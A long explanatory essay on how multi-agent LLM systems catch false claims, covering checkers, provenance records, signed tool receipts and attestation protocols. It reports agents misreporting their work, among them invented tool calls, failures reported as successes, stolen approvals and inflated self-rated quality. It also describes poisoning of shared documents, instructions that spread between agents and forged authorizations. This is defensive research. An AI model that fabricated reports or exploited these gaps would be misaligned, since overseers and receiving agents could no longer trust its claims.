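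A team of agents sometimes already has the evidence it needs to catch an error, without consulting outside sources. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A checker could have caught many of these errors by rereading the team's own records.

### Missing and irrelevant evidence

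A search can fail because nobody published the evidence, the checker can't open it, or the query was poor. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) identifies missing evidence and failed retrieval as primary sources of error. Filtering for reliable publishers can leave even less evidence. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, only 9.6% of the links found for HoVER claims with two connected facts passed the filter.

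Some checkers treat a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim. Trinh and colleagues' pipeline returns "not supported" whether the evidence contradicts the claim or is missing. That may be acceptable for a famous event, which would normally leave traces, but it is a poor rule for a team of agents, where only one agent may have read a private file. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework that checks financial agents' claims against company filings, can abstain when it can neither prove a claim nor show a violation. MERMAID can only return true or false. When Cao and colleagues reviewed 166 verdicts that disagreed with the datasets' labels, they couldn't settle roughly one in seven.

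Irrelevant evidence is harder to notice because the checker appears to have done its job. Search tools often rank passages by their similarity to the query, and a notice of a planned inspection closely resembles the claim that the inspection took place. An agent might even cite the notice as proof. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the checker fetches the cited source itself and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve it. It compares exact values, such as amounts of money, mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the rest of the agent's argument can't influence it.

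Even then, a model may miss a visible defect. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two model-based checkers on 24 files of evidence about computer networks. Each file contained one of four kinds of planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw output from a device. Both checkers accepted all 24 files. A simple program with rules for those four kinds of defect rejected all 24 and accepted all six clean files. Having rules written for these defects gave the program an advantage, but a rule that compares dates is easy to add.

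### Sources that the checker and the agents share

If the town's website wrongly lists the inspection as complete, the search agent and the checker may both read that page and agree. A filter for reliable publishers might not help, since a town's official website would probably pass it.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how much it matters whether a checker fails on the same bad evidence as the agents. In their model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same bad evidence and are each wrong 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 11.57% of all cases. A checker that decided every case and was wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the shared evidence was bad, would reduce this to 2%. If the checker instead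 fails whenever the shared evidence is bad, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, slightly worse than having no checker.

Attackers can create this situation by planting documents, which is known as poisoning. In *Fact2Fiction* (2025), evidence planted at a rate of 1% misled two agent-based fact-checkers in 42.4% and 46.0% of cases. ARGUS was least effective when the falsehood came from a shared collection of documents. Storing evidence adds to the danger, because a false page saved in a system like MERMAID could affect how it checks every later claim about the same dam. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, lists such memory poisoning among the severe risks.

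One response is to consult several sources held by different organizations. In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present SecureCollaRAG, which filters documents before a model reads them.

1. Each source returns its five most relevant documents.
2. SecureCollaRAG links similar documents in a graph. A graph neural network, a model trained to classify points from their features and links, gives each document a credibility score between 0 and 1.
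3. A language model checks documents with middling scores for violations of common sense, and the network scores them again.
4. SecureCollaRAG discards documents with low scores and updates the reliability of each source.

The update is

new reliability = w × old reliability + (1 − w) × average credibility of the source's latest documents,

where w sets how slowly the score changes. If w is 0.8, a source with a reliability of 0.5 whose latest documents average 0.1 falls to 0.42. If its documents stay that poor, its reliability approaches 0.1.

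Wang and colleagues tested SecureCollaRAG with three models, three kinds of attack and four datasets covering medicine, finance and general knowledge. They measured attack success as the share of answers that a judging model marked wrong, which includes ordinary mistakes. On medical questions with DeepSeek-V3, a strong poisoning attack succeeded 97.00% of the time when the model consulted a single malicious source and 78.80% when it consulted several sources without a filter. SecureCollaRAG reduced this to 5.24%, so its scoring lowered the rate far more than the extra sources alone did. It beat FilterRAG, a simpler filter based on keyword density, in 32 of 36 comparisons. Results were weaker on general knowledge, where a subtler attack still succeeded in 21% to 27% of cases.

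These results depend on fewer than half of the sources being malicious and on the attackers working independently. The formal guarantee also assumes that honest and planted documents form separate clusters, which an attacker would try to prevent. Counting sources can also mislead, since three websites that copied the town's error amount to one source. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend that designers check whether sources are independent and distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition. A method that relies on agreement might also discount the council minutes if only one source held them.

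### Where to place the check

Checking every message gives the team the best chance of stopping a false claim before another agent relies on it. But it uses the most resources and can still miss a bad inference from true facts or a falsehood in a shared source.

Checking only selected agents or links doesn't always save many tokens. Xie and colleagues' Balanced mode checks uncertain claims from agents that summarize, combine or decide. In their star-shaped team, it used almost as many tokens as Strict mode, presumably because most messages went through the hub. In their full mesh, it used almost exactly as many as Speed mode, which suggests that few claims qualified for checking. A false claim from an unchecked agent goes through with only a warning.

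Checking only the final answer takes the least work, but that answer may no longer contain the false claim. The recommendation about the dam never mentions 2024, so the checker would have no inspection date to look up. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before a team voted. The agent changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never improved accuracy, because the other agents had already stated their solutions. They don't describe this agent as searching for evidence, but a search at that point would have come just as late.

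When a team can check only some of its final answers, the best ones to check depend on how often bad evidence misleads each agent. In the version of Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model described above, where bad evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, it works to check the answers on which the agents disagree. If that rate rises to 90%, unanimous answers become the better target because nearly a quarter of them are false. All nine agents are right in about 12.1% of cases (0.9 × 0.8⁹) and all nine are wrong in about 3.9% (0.1 × 0.9⁹).

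A late check may also remove a false claim but leave the conclusions that other agents drew from it. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records which claims depend on which others, so that withdrawing one claim identifies everything that depends on it. Withdrawing the 2024 inspection would flag both the low risk estimate and the advice to wait until 2029, if the system had recorded those links as the agents worked.

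## Does recording where each claim came from stop it from being distorted?

Agents can trace a conclusion back to a bad source more easily if each claim comes with its source. When agents pass on plain text, they often drop the source, and the claim changes as they reword it. A provenance record guards against both problems by keeping the claim, its source and its evidence in separate fields.

Suppose the search agent in the dam team reads the notice more carefully this time. It sees that the town announced an inspection for 2024, but it finds no report that the inspection took place. It could write this record:

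| Field | Content | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Engineers inspected the dam in 2024. | The exact statement in question |
| Support status | Not enough information | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Source | Notice on the town's website, January 2024 | Where to look |
| Evidence | "Engineers will inspect the dam in May." | The passage behind the claim |
| Path | Search agent | Which agents have handled the claim |

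The next table shows the claim as it passes through three agents, first as plain text and then as a record. The source and evidence fields stay the same throughout.

| Agent | Plain text | Claim and status in the record | Path in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | The town announced a 2024 inspection, so engineers may have inspected the dam, but I found no report. | Engineers inspected the dam in 2024. Not enough information. | Search agent |
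| Lead agent | According to the town, engineers probably inspected the dam in 2024. | Unchanged | Search agent, lead |
| Writer | Engineers inspected the dam in 2024. | Unchanged | Search agent, lead, writer |

The plain-text column is invented, but experiments have found the same kinds of loss. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Each agent was told to share "the important parts", which encourages omissions, so agents told to copy everything would probably lose less.

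Even when a model keeps the content of a claim, it may change how certain the claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20% of the medical examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it.

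*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a structured field can hide doubt about whether its value is correct. A field that contained only "Last inspection: 2024" would look more certain than the search agent's original sentence, so support status needs its own field.

A label naming the agent that produced each message is a simple forerunner of the provenance record. *Prompt Infection* (2024) tested such labels against malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. Labels alone cut the attack success rate by only 5%, but combining them with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions reduced the rate to 3%.

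### Five agents in a row

Cao and Dou (2026) tested full records in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and used only those that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. Each claim passed through five agents, and each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next one. The agents had no new evidence and no way to verify anything.

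In the plain-text condition, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other condition, each agent received a record with the five fields above and returned the claim and its provenance as JSON, a text format with labeled fields. Cao and Dou used five small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Some pipelines used one model throughout, and others passed the claim from Qwen to Gemma, then to Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. Every claim went through each pipeline three times with different random seeds.

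A separate model checked whether each output implied the original claim and whether the original implied the output. If both are true, the two statements are equivalent. If only the output implies the original, the agent has added something, such as "and found no cracks". If only the original implies the output, the agent has dropped something. An output can also contradict the original, or lose the original's meaning without contradicting it. The table shows the percentage of outputs in each class after the fifth agent.

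| Relation to the original claim | One model, plain text | One model, records | Five models, plain text | Five models, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67 | 96.95 | 31.33 | 95.73 |
| Expanded | 14.67 | 0.49 | 28.93 | 0.67 |
| Contracted | 3.87 | 0.04 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| Contradicted | 11.37 | 1.57 | 20.67 | 2.07 |
| Lost | 7.43 | 0.95 | 12.33 | 1.40 |

The records also stopped most embellishment. Cao and Dou split each output into small statements and measured the share that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported. The records reduced the average share from 0.311 to 0.021 with one model throughout, and from 0.590 to 0.029 with five models.

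These differences are too large to dismiss, although the classes are approximate. Cao and Dou counted one statement as implying another if the model gave the implication a probability of at least 30%. They chose this threshold because it agreed best with 145 human-reviewed labels, but they don't report how close the agreement was.

The experiment also can't show that mixing models makes distortion worse. In the mixed pipeline with plain text, 79.27% of claims were still equivalent after Llama, but only 41.60% were after Mistral. One model that rewrites freely could account for much of the distortion, and Cao and Dou didn't change the order of the models to test this.

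### Damaged records

The agents were better at preserving the claims than at preserving the provenance records. An output counted as a complete record only if the JSON was valid, the status, source and evidence matched what the agent had received, and the path and step count were right. In the mixed pipeline, Mistral returned a complete record in only 64.60% of cases, although 95.80% of its claims were equivalent to the original. The paper doesn't break the failures down by check, so some may be harmless miscounts and others may be lost sources.

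At the next stage, 99.93% of Granite's outputs passed. The test compared each output with the record supplied at that stage, so Granite could have passed by accurately copying a damaged record rather than repairing it.

Cao and Dou don't calculate how many records survived the whole chain, but their figures give upper and lower bounds. In the mixed pipeline, at most 64.60% of chains passed at every stage, because only that many passed at Mistral's. The failure rates at the five stages add up to 35.80%, so at least 64.20% passed at every stage. With one model throughout, the same reasoning gives a range from about 52% to 84%. A developer who relies on the path or source field would want to know the whole-chain rate, which is lower than the single-stage rates suggest.

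### Accurate copies of false claims

Cao and Dou's framework preserved each claim's wording and its correct status, which came from FEVER's human labels. The framework does not verify or block claims. In a working team, an agent has to fill in the status. If the search agent misread the notice, it would write "supported", and the other agents would pass on the false claim and its false status just as reliably.

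Some of the distortions that the records prevented may have been improvements. FEVER's "not enough info" label means that Wikipedia doesn't settle a claim, so the claim may be false. A model that corrected a false claim would be counted as contradicting the original. Cao and Dou acknowledge that a contradiction isn't necessarily an error, but they don't check how many of the contradictions were true.

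It is also unclear how much of the gain came from provenance. A record has a separate field for the claim, which an agent can fill by copying, whereas an agent that has to write a "verified summary" of a single sentence has more reason to rephrase or elaborate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced distortion in chains of repeated translation, without any provenance records.

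Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested the effect of format more directly. Agents passed on briefs of twelve invented facts six times, in five formats without provenance fields. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. When the prompt told the agents to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, ordinary prose did best, keeping all the facts, while JSON kept 99.8% and used 36% more tokens.

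The format mattered more with a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters. JSON lost 4.7 percentage points between the first and the sixth agent, while unrestricted prose lost 21.8. But the weak model dropped many facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, and prose with the copying instruction still ended slightly ahead of JSON. Cao and Dou's models fall between these two in size, so both the JSON format and an implied instruction to copy could explain part of their result. They could have tested this by giving agents a JSON object with only a claim field, or plain text with an instruction to copy it, but they leave tests of single components to future work.

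Zeng also introduced an error into chains that ran on the weak model, replacing one person's name with a wrong one after the third agent. The wrong name survived the next three agents in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In copies of the same chains without the replacement, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%. No other fact in the brief could have revealed the mistake, so the agents had no way to correct it. A receiver can notice a false claim only if the record contains something that conflicts with it.

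The evidence field in the dam record quotes a notice written in the future tense, so a checking agent could see that it doesn't show a completed inspection. If the agents had passed the claim along as plain text, the quotation would probably have been lost before the claim reached the writer.

### Who fills in the fields

A quotation helps only if it is real. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems record evidence and actions, distinguishes three ways a link can enter a record. Software around the agent can log the link as it happens, such as when the agent opens a page. A person or model can infer it afterwards, such as by judging that the page supports a claim. Or the agent can declare it, such as by adding a citation. The survey rates declared links as the weakest, because a cited source may not support the claim. The agents in Cao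 and Dou's pipelines returned the provenance fields themselves. None of them had instructions to deceive, but a malicious agent could write "supported" for a claim that its source doesn't support.

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant, uses software to do most of this work instead of leaving it to the agent. It logs every tool call with the inputs, the time, the model, and a fingerprint of each file that the agent read or changed. It labels a link "declared" if the model's statement is the only evidence for it, and never upgrades that label. For the dam, such a log could show that the search agent opened the notice but no inspection report, though not whether the agent understood the notice.

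*NumTrace* (2026) tests whether an agent has understood the numbers in a financial report. For each number, it records the exact place in the source document, the meaning the agent stated (such as the company, period and unit), and the number's actual meaning there. It also records any calculation and the first logged stage at which an error appears. This catches an agent that copies a real figure but assigns it to the wrong year. The scoring relies on reference answers that the agent never sees, so the method suits tests better than live work, where nobody has the answers yet.

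### Following an error through a graph of claims

When a record travels with a claim, the receiver decides what to do with the claim. The message-screening layer by Xie and colleagues instead keeps its records in one place and acts on them itself. It stores them as a lineage graph, in which each node is a single claim with its sender and time, and the links show which claims support or contradict others. The layer trusts the part of the graph that consists of confirmed claims.

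1. The layer splits a new message into single claims.
2. A small model compares each claim with the confirmed ones. Claims that follow from them become green, claims that contradict them become red, and all others become yellow.
3. Green claims go through and join the confirmed part. Whether the layer verifies a yellow claim depends on the operating mode: Speed mode verifies none, Balanced mode some and Strict mode all. Verified claims also become confirmed.
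4. If any claim is red, the layer returns the message for a rewrite. Otherwise it releases the message.

Suppose the graph contains a confirmed claim that the engineers canceled the 2024 inspection. If the lead agent then writes "inspected two years ago", the layer should mark that claim red and return the message, even though the wording has changed. Without the confirmed cancellation, the claim would be yellow, and in Speed mode the writer would receive it with a warning.

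The final product was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs in Speed mode, 93% in Balanced mode and 94% in Strict mode. These are averages over three frameworks and three ways of phrasing the false claim. The lowest single result was 58.3%, in Speed mode in the star-shaped team.

Even Speed mode, the least resource-intensive, used about two-thirds more tokens per safely completed task than agents that only reviewed their own messages, and took 150 seconds instead of 92.

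Splitting messages into single claims seems to matter a great deal. When Xie and colleagues stopped splitting messages in Strict mode, only 40.0% of runs stayed free of the planted claim. They also adapted AGrail, an existing safety filter, to judge whole messages and replace unsafe ones with a placeholder. AGrail kept the planted claim out of 79% of final products, but only 11% of its runs ended with a product that was both clean and usable. Removing a whole message also removes the work the next agent needs.

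The graph's own contribution is harder to determine. In Speed mode, no yellow claim can become confirmed, so someone has to supply the first trusted facts. The layer can block a falsehood only if it conflicts with those facts or with something that follows from them. Warnings on yellow claims may also have helped by making agents more cautious. Xie and colleagues removed the comparison and the outside verification together, which left 14.4% of runs clean, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

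Trusting confirmed claims is also risky, because if a false claim enters the confirmed part, the layer will mark a later true claim red and send it back. In a test on hand-labeled claims, one in five of the claims the small model marked green did not follow from the evidence. The published percentages fit a test set of 52 claims, of which the model marked only five green, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. A larger version of the model made no such mistakes on the same test, but Xie and colleagues used the small one because they had limited computing power.

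The layer can also rebuild the graph from the messages of a finished task and show which agent introduced a false claim and which agents repeated it. This would help a team that found the mistake in the dam report months later, although it couldn't undo decisions the town had already made.

### Gaps in what systems record and test

Records of claims cover only part of what shapes an agent's output. A full record would also include the tools the agent called, the memories it retrieved, the messages it received and any later corrections. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found that most systems record a few of these parts well. Systems that link claims to evidence mostly deal with retrieved documents and final answers, and rarely with memory or messages between agents. Safety systems track untrusted data into tool calls but often don't record whether evidence supports a claim. The memory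 systems in the survey all keep at least some information about what they store and retrieve, but none fully handles contradictory entries.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues rated six families of benchmarks, with 25 catalog entries in all.

| Part of the chain | Families with strong coverage |
|---|---|
| Evidence for claims | Document retrieval |
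| Tool calls | Tool use, security |
| Memory | Memory, security |
| Work by several agents | Multi-agent, debugging |
| Attacks | Security |
| Links between the parts | None |
| Recovery after an error | None |

The table gives each family the rating of its best benchmark, so the ratings are generous. Even so, no benchmark in the catalog tests the whole chain. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, without an independent second rater.

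The missing links are difficult to test because a log records the order of events but not which event made a difference. To find out whether the notice caused the advice to wait until 2029, someone would have to rerun the dam team without the notice and see whether the advice changed. A change would show that the notice influenced the advice, but someone would still have to read the notice to judge whether it justified the advice. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the field needs labeled links and replayable runs more than it needs additional tasks.

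They also found no system whose published description showed that its logs were protected against later changes. Without that protection, whoever operates an agent could delete or reorder entries before anyone else reads them. This is a serious problem for a receiver who has to rely on someone else's record, though it matters little to a developer fixing their own system.

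## Can an agent prove what it says it did?

Suppose a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. It also claims that a manager named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. An unsigned provenance record could list all three claims, but the customer-service agent would fill in the record itself.

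A digital signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender did what it says it did. If an agent lies and signs the message with its own key, the signature is still valid.

An attestation avoids this problem because another party signs it. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this idea to messages between agents. In its protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, each claim comes with signed records that the receiver can check without contacting the sender.

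### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns any text into a short string called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding two different texts with the same hash is impractical.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the message since.

An append-only log lets its operator add records but not secretly alter old ones. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The operator signs this top hash together with the number of records to produce a checkpoint. Changing an old record would change the top hash, so the log would no longer match checkpoints that other people had kept.

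To show that a record is in the log, its holder supplies the neighboring hash at each level, and the receiver recalculates the top hash. For n records this takes about log₂ n hashes, so 20 are enough for a log of a million records.

### What current protocols establish

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a common format that agents from different companies use to find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its skills and address, and version 1.0 lets the owner sign the card. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) accurately describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but they verify only identity.

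*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the A2A specification and found 11 weaknesses that remain even when everyone follows all the rules and uses every optional safeguard. A signature on an agent's card confirms who published it, but not whether the agent has the skills it advertises. An agent that hands over a task can't see what the other agent does with it. In a chain of agents, each one knows only its immediate caller's identity, so the last agent can't tell who made the original request.

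The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. A tool can carry annotations, such as a note that it only reads data. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls these annotations hints and requires software to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

Signed mandates for purchases, such as those used in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, come closer to proof. A mandate records who authorized a purchase, what limits they set, and when the authorization expires.

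| Mechanism | What the receiver can check | What remains the sender's word |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated A2A or MCP connection | Who is at the other end | Everything in the message |
| Signed Agent Card | Who published the card | The agent's skills and actions |
| Signed mandate | Who authorized a purchase, and its limits | Whether tests passed or a file exists |

### Receipts from outside the model

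An agent's developer can catch many false reports with a simpler method than Proof-Carrying Messages. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which ordinary software runs each tool call and signs a receipt with a key the language model never has. The model therefore can't write a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. Each receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the time and the number of results. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the mismatch.

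Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with an inserted falsehood. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Zero-knowledge proofs, another cryptographic method, can show that a particular model produced an output. Basu points out that they take minutes per query and would certify a false answer if the model had computed it correctly.

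NabaOS uses the same secret key to sign receipts and to check them, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable for a user checking their own agent, but not for two companies that don't trust each other. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) avoids the shared key by using public-key signatures and a tamper-evident log. It also distinguishes a call that failed from one that never ran, since agents sometimes describe either as a success.

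### Checking the refund request

Proof-Carrying Messages adds rules for what each record proves. The refund request would go through these steps:

1. Before each tool call, the customer-service agent asks a separate service, the signer, for permission. The signer logs its decision. If the call needs a person's approval, it also logs the request and Alice's answer.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the calls that matter, such as the software tests, and reports the results directly to the signer.
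3. The agent writes its message and attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer signs the whole message as coming from that agent.
4. The payments agent's software checks the signature, the records and their place in the log, using public keys that it already trusts.
5. It marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

A claim is proven if a record the agent didn't make shows exactly what the claim states. It is unproven if the evidence is missing, comes only from the agent, or shows less than the claim states. For example, an attempt to connect to a server doesn't show that the connection succeeded. A claim fails if its evidence is invalid or contradicts it, and one failed claim is enough to reject the whole message.

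Ghosh's demonstration shows how small changes to the request affect the outcome.

| Message from the customer-service agent | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $120, with the record of Alice's approval | Accept | The records show her approval, and the amount is within her limit. |
| The same, plus an unsupported claim that the tests passed | Accept as unproven | The test claim is only the agent's word. |
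| Refund $120, with one record's hash altered | Reject | The record doesn't match its hash. |
| Refund $500, with the record of Alice's approval | Reject | The amount exceeds $200. |

Unlike STAR's checker, the receiver can leave a claim undecided. It can therefore still consider a claim from an honest agent that has no evidence, but it should treat the claim as testimony rather than fact.

### Why the agent's own report never counts

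The agent can also run a tool itself and report the result to the signer. The signer logs the report, but the log proves only that the agent made the report. The agent may have invented the result, or someone may have manipulated the agent through text that it read. The signer therefore marks each result with its origin in a field that the agent can't edit, so the agent can't change the recorded origin by writing "reported by the executor" elsewhere in the result.

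An agent can also mislead with genuine records, because it chooses the names of its own calls. It could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, ask Alice to approve the request, and then cite her approval of "refund-81-approved". An early draft of the protocol allowed this. The current version requires three linked records: the agent's call, the signer's question to Alice, and her answer. When a request requires approval, the receiver's software also checks that what Alice approved covers that request.

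A command can run the tests and then report success even if the tests fail, and the executor would accurately record that reported success. The protocol therefore accepts only plain commands that start with one of 42 listed test programs. An agent could still choose settings under which no tests run, so Ghosh tells receivers to compare the command with the ones they normally accept.

### Authority that can only narrow

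Alice can also give her approval as a grant, a signed permission with limits. Suppose the grant allows the customer-service agent to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and to pass the permission on. The agent could then ask the signer to give an assistant agent a grant for up to $100 on the same order for half an hour. It couldn't obtain one for $300, for another order or for two hours.

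The old grant must allow every request that the new grant allows. The software checks this limit by limit. Lowering the limit from "at most $200" to "at most $100" passes, because the second implies the first. A new grant that lowers the amount but omits the order number fails, because it would allow refunds on any order.

The signer applies the rule before it signs a grant, and the receiver checks the whole chain again. Ghosh tested the receiver's check by signing 11 improper grants with the genuine key, as a faulty signer might, and the receiver rejected all of them. Nobody can revoke a grant before it expires, so the protocol limits grants issued by people to 24 hours.

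An experiment with A2A shows why agents shouldn't hold the keys used to create authorizations. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a system in which four agents process a medical reimbursement. All the agents that created or checked authorizations shared one secret key. The hospital's agent used the key to raise a limit from €120 to €9,000, and the changed request passed every check.

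In separate tests, the system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The one that succeeded added a permission to approve reimbursements, which passed because the software checked the order of the agents but not whether their permissions had grown. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original signature throughout the chain or using permissions that can only narrow. Proof-Carrying Messages does the latter.

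### A benchmark of 712 lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which were lies. The messages came from real test runs, web requests, file writes and recorded approvals, and Ghosh labeled each one by what had actually happened. The 16 classes of lies include invented events, failures reported as successes, altered records, replayed old messages, widened permissions and misleading spellings of web addresses.

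The receiver rejected 626 lies, accepted 76 as unproven and accepted 10 as proven. All 10 relied on stale evidence. In five, a test had passed but failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the agent cited a file it had since overwritten. A receiver that ignored the distinction between proven and unproven claims would have acted on 86 lies instead of 10.

Ghosh also modeled what six existing protocols would let a receiver check.

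| Check | Lies accepted (of 712) | Main lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 | None |
| uAgents, where the sender signs each message | 702 | Messages meant for another receiver |
| Signed web requests (RFC 9421) with a replay check | 682 | Most replayed messages |
| SCITT, which requires records from a trusted log | 550 | Forged evidence |
| Verifiable Intent mandates | 509 | False permissions and approvals |
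| AP2 mandates | 504 | False permissions and approvals |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 | All but stale evidence |

Even combined, AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 let 365 lies through. SCITT can show that a record is genuine but has no rule about which claim the record supports, so an agent can cite a real record of one event as proof of another. AP2's mandates caught none of the 450 lies about tests, websites and files.

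The comparison favors Proof-Carrying Messages in several ways. Ghosh developed both the protocol and the benchmark, and the lies concern the kinds of claim the protocol was designed to check. Mandates serve a different purpose, so their failure on test results is unsurprising. Ghosh also modeled the other protocols from their specifications rather than running their software.

Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve the protocol. In the first run, the receiver accepted 23 of 687 lies, including approvals of a smaller amount than the one requested. Ghosh then fixed three flaws, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The final figure therefore partly measures how well the protocol handles lies that Ghosh had already seen, and an outside team with new lies might find more gaps.

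Ghosh missed two of the four targets set in advance. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had suitable evidence, but only 76 of 78 (97.4%) were proved. In both failures, an agent had reached a website but received a "page not found" error. The executor recorded an error, so the receiver rejected the true message. The receiver also rejected 18 of 35 true messages that contained unusual spellings or number formats.

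A typical message with one claim and its proof is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Ordinary software checks it in about a millisecond, so no language model has to read the evidence. The sender has to wait about a second for a checkpoint that includes its latest records.

### Recorded events and facts about the world

The first version supports only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file. In the dam team, the search agent could prove that it had reached the town's website, but not that engineers had inspected the dam. The engineers' firm could sign a statement about the inspection, but the lead agent would then have to trust the firm.

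A proven event may also be out of date, as in the 10 accepted lies. The receiver can refuse old evidence, or evidence from before the last change to the code. If it has the file, it can compare the file's hash with the one in the claim. Ghosh has designed a later version in which the message includes everything the agent did after the cited event. This would reveal a subsequent test failure but add about a kilobyte for each additional record.

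In the current version, the sender chooses which records to disclose. It can prove that it contacted one server but not that it contacted no others.

All of this depends on the signer, because one key signs the messages, the grants and the log's checkpoints, and someone who stole it could forge all three. Outside witnesses can sign checkpoints too, which would expose a rewritten log, but they don't sign messages or grants. The executor also has to report accurately. If one company runs the agent, the signer and the executor, a receiver outside that company has to trust it. The arrangement still protects against an agent that makes mistakes or is influenced by an attacker, as long as the agent can't control the signer or the executor.

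### When agents rate themselves

Before anyone can check an agent's work, a system has to choose which agent gets the task. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) shows how relying on quality scores that agents report themselves can lead the system to choose a worse agent. If the system always picks the highest score, it will choose an agent with a true quality of 0.55 that claims 0.97 over an honest agent at 0.95. Adding more honest agents doesn't help as long as the exaggerated score is still the highest.

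Prakash simulated 10 agents, three of which overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45. In a second test, three versions of Claude answered 10 reasoning questions. The weakest, which was instructed to write only one or two sentences, claimed the highest score.

| How the system chose an agent | Simulated quality (0 to 1) | Claude test (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| By self-declared score | 0.55 | 8.90 |
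| By attested score | 0.95 | 9.30 |

The effect depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Self-declared scores did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 simulated settings, mostly where at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and exaggerated considerably. Attested scores did no better than random choice in the Claude test, but that test is too small to show much.

The simulation also doesn't test attestation itself. In the attested condition, the system was given each agent's true quality, so 0.95 is the result with perfect scores. In practice, someone would have to measure quality, and Prakash built no service to do that.

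Prakash proposes labeling each score to show whether the agent claimed it, the system observed it in earlier tasks, a trusted organization attested it, or an outside service measured it on standard tests. A system could then ignore self-declared scores or give them less weight. An earlier paper on the same protocol, *LDP* (2026), suggests that the labels alone won't improve results. Accurate provenance data did not significantly improve the answers that a system combined from several agents, and noisy provenance data made them worse.

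*EAIR* (2026) found similar problems in simulated company teams, where agents rated their own suitability for a task. In 149 of 240 runs, the task did not go to the only agent that had the relevant company policy. The paper recommends choosing agents by independently assessed expertise.

For A2A, Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement about a specific skill, with an expiry date. The limit to one skill matters because an agent with a genuine record in one skill can win tasks in a related skill where it has no record (Xia and Wang, 2026, *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*).

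## How should an agent's track record change how far it is believed?

A fixed team that answers a series of questions can measure its members' quality itself. If one of the dam team's search agents misread three notices last month, the lead agent has reason to doubt that agent's next report before anyone opens the source. Turning past results into a trust score for each agent is hard because a team often learns only whether its joint answer was good.

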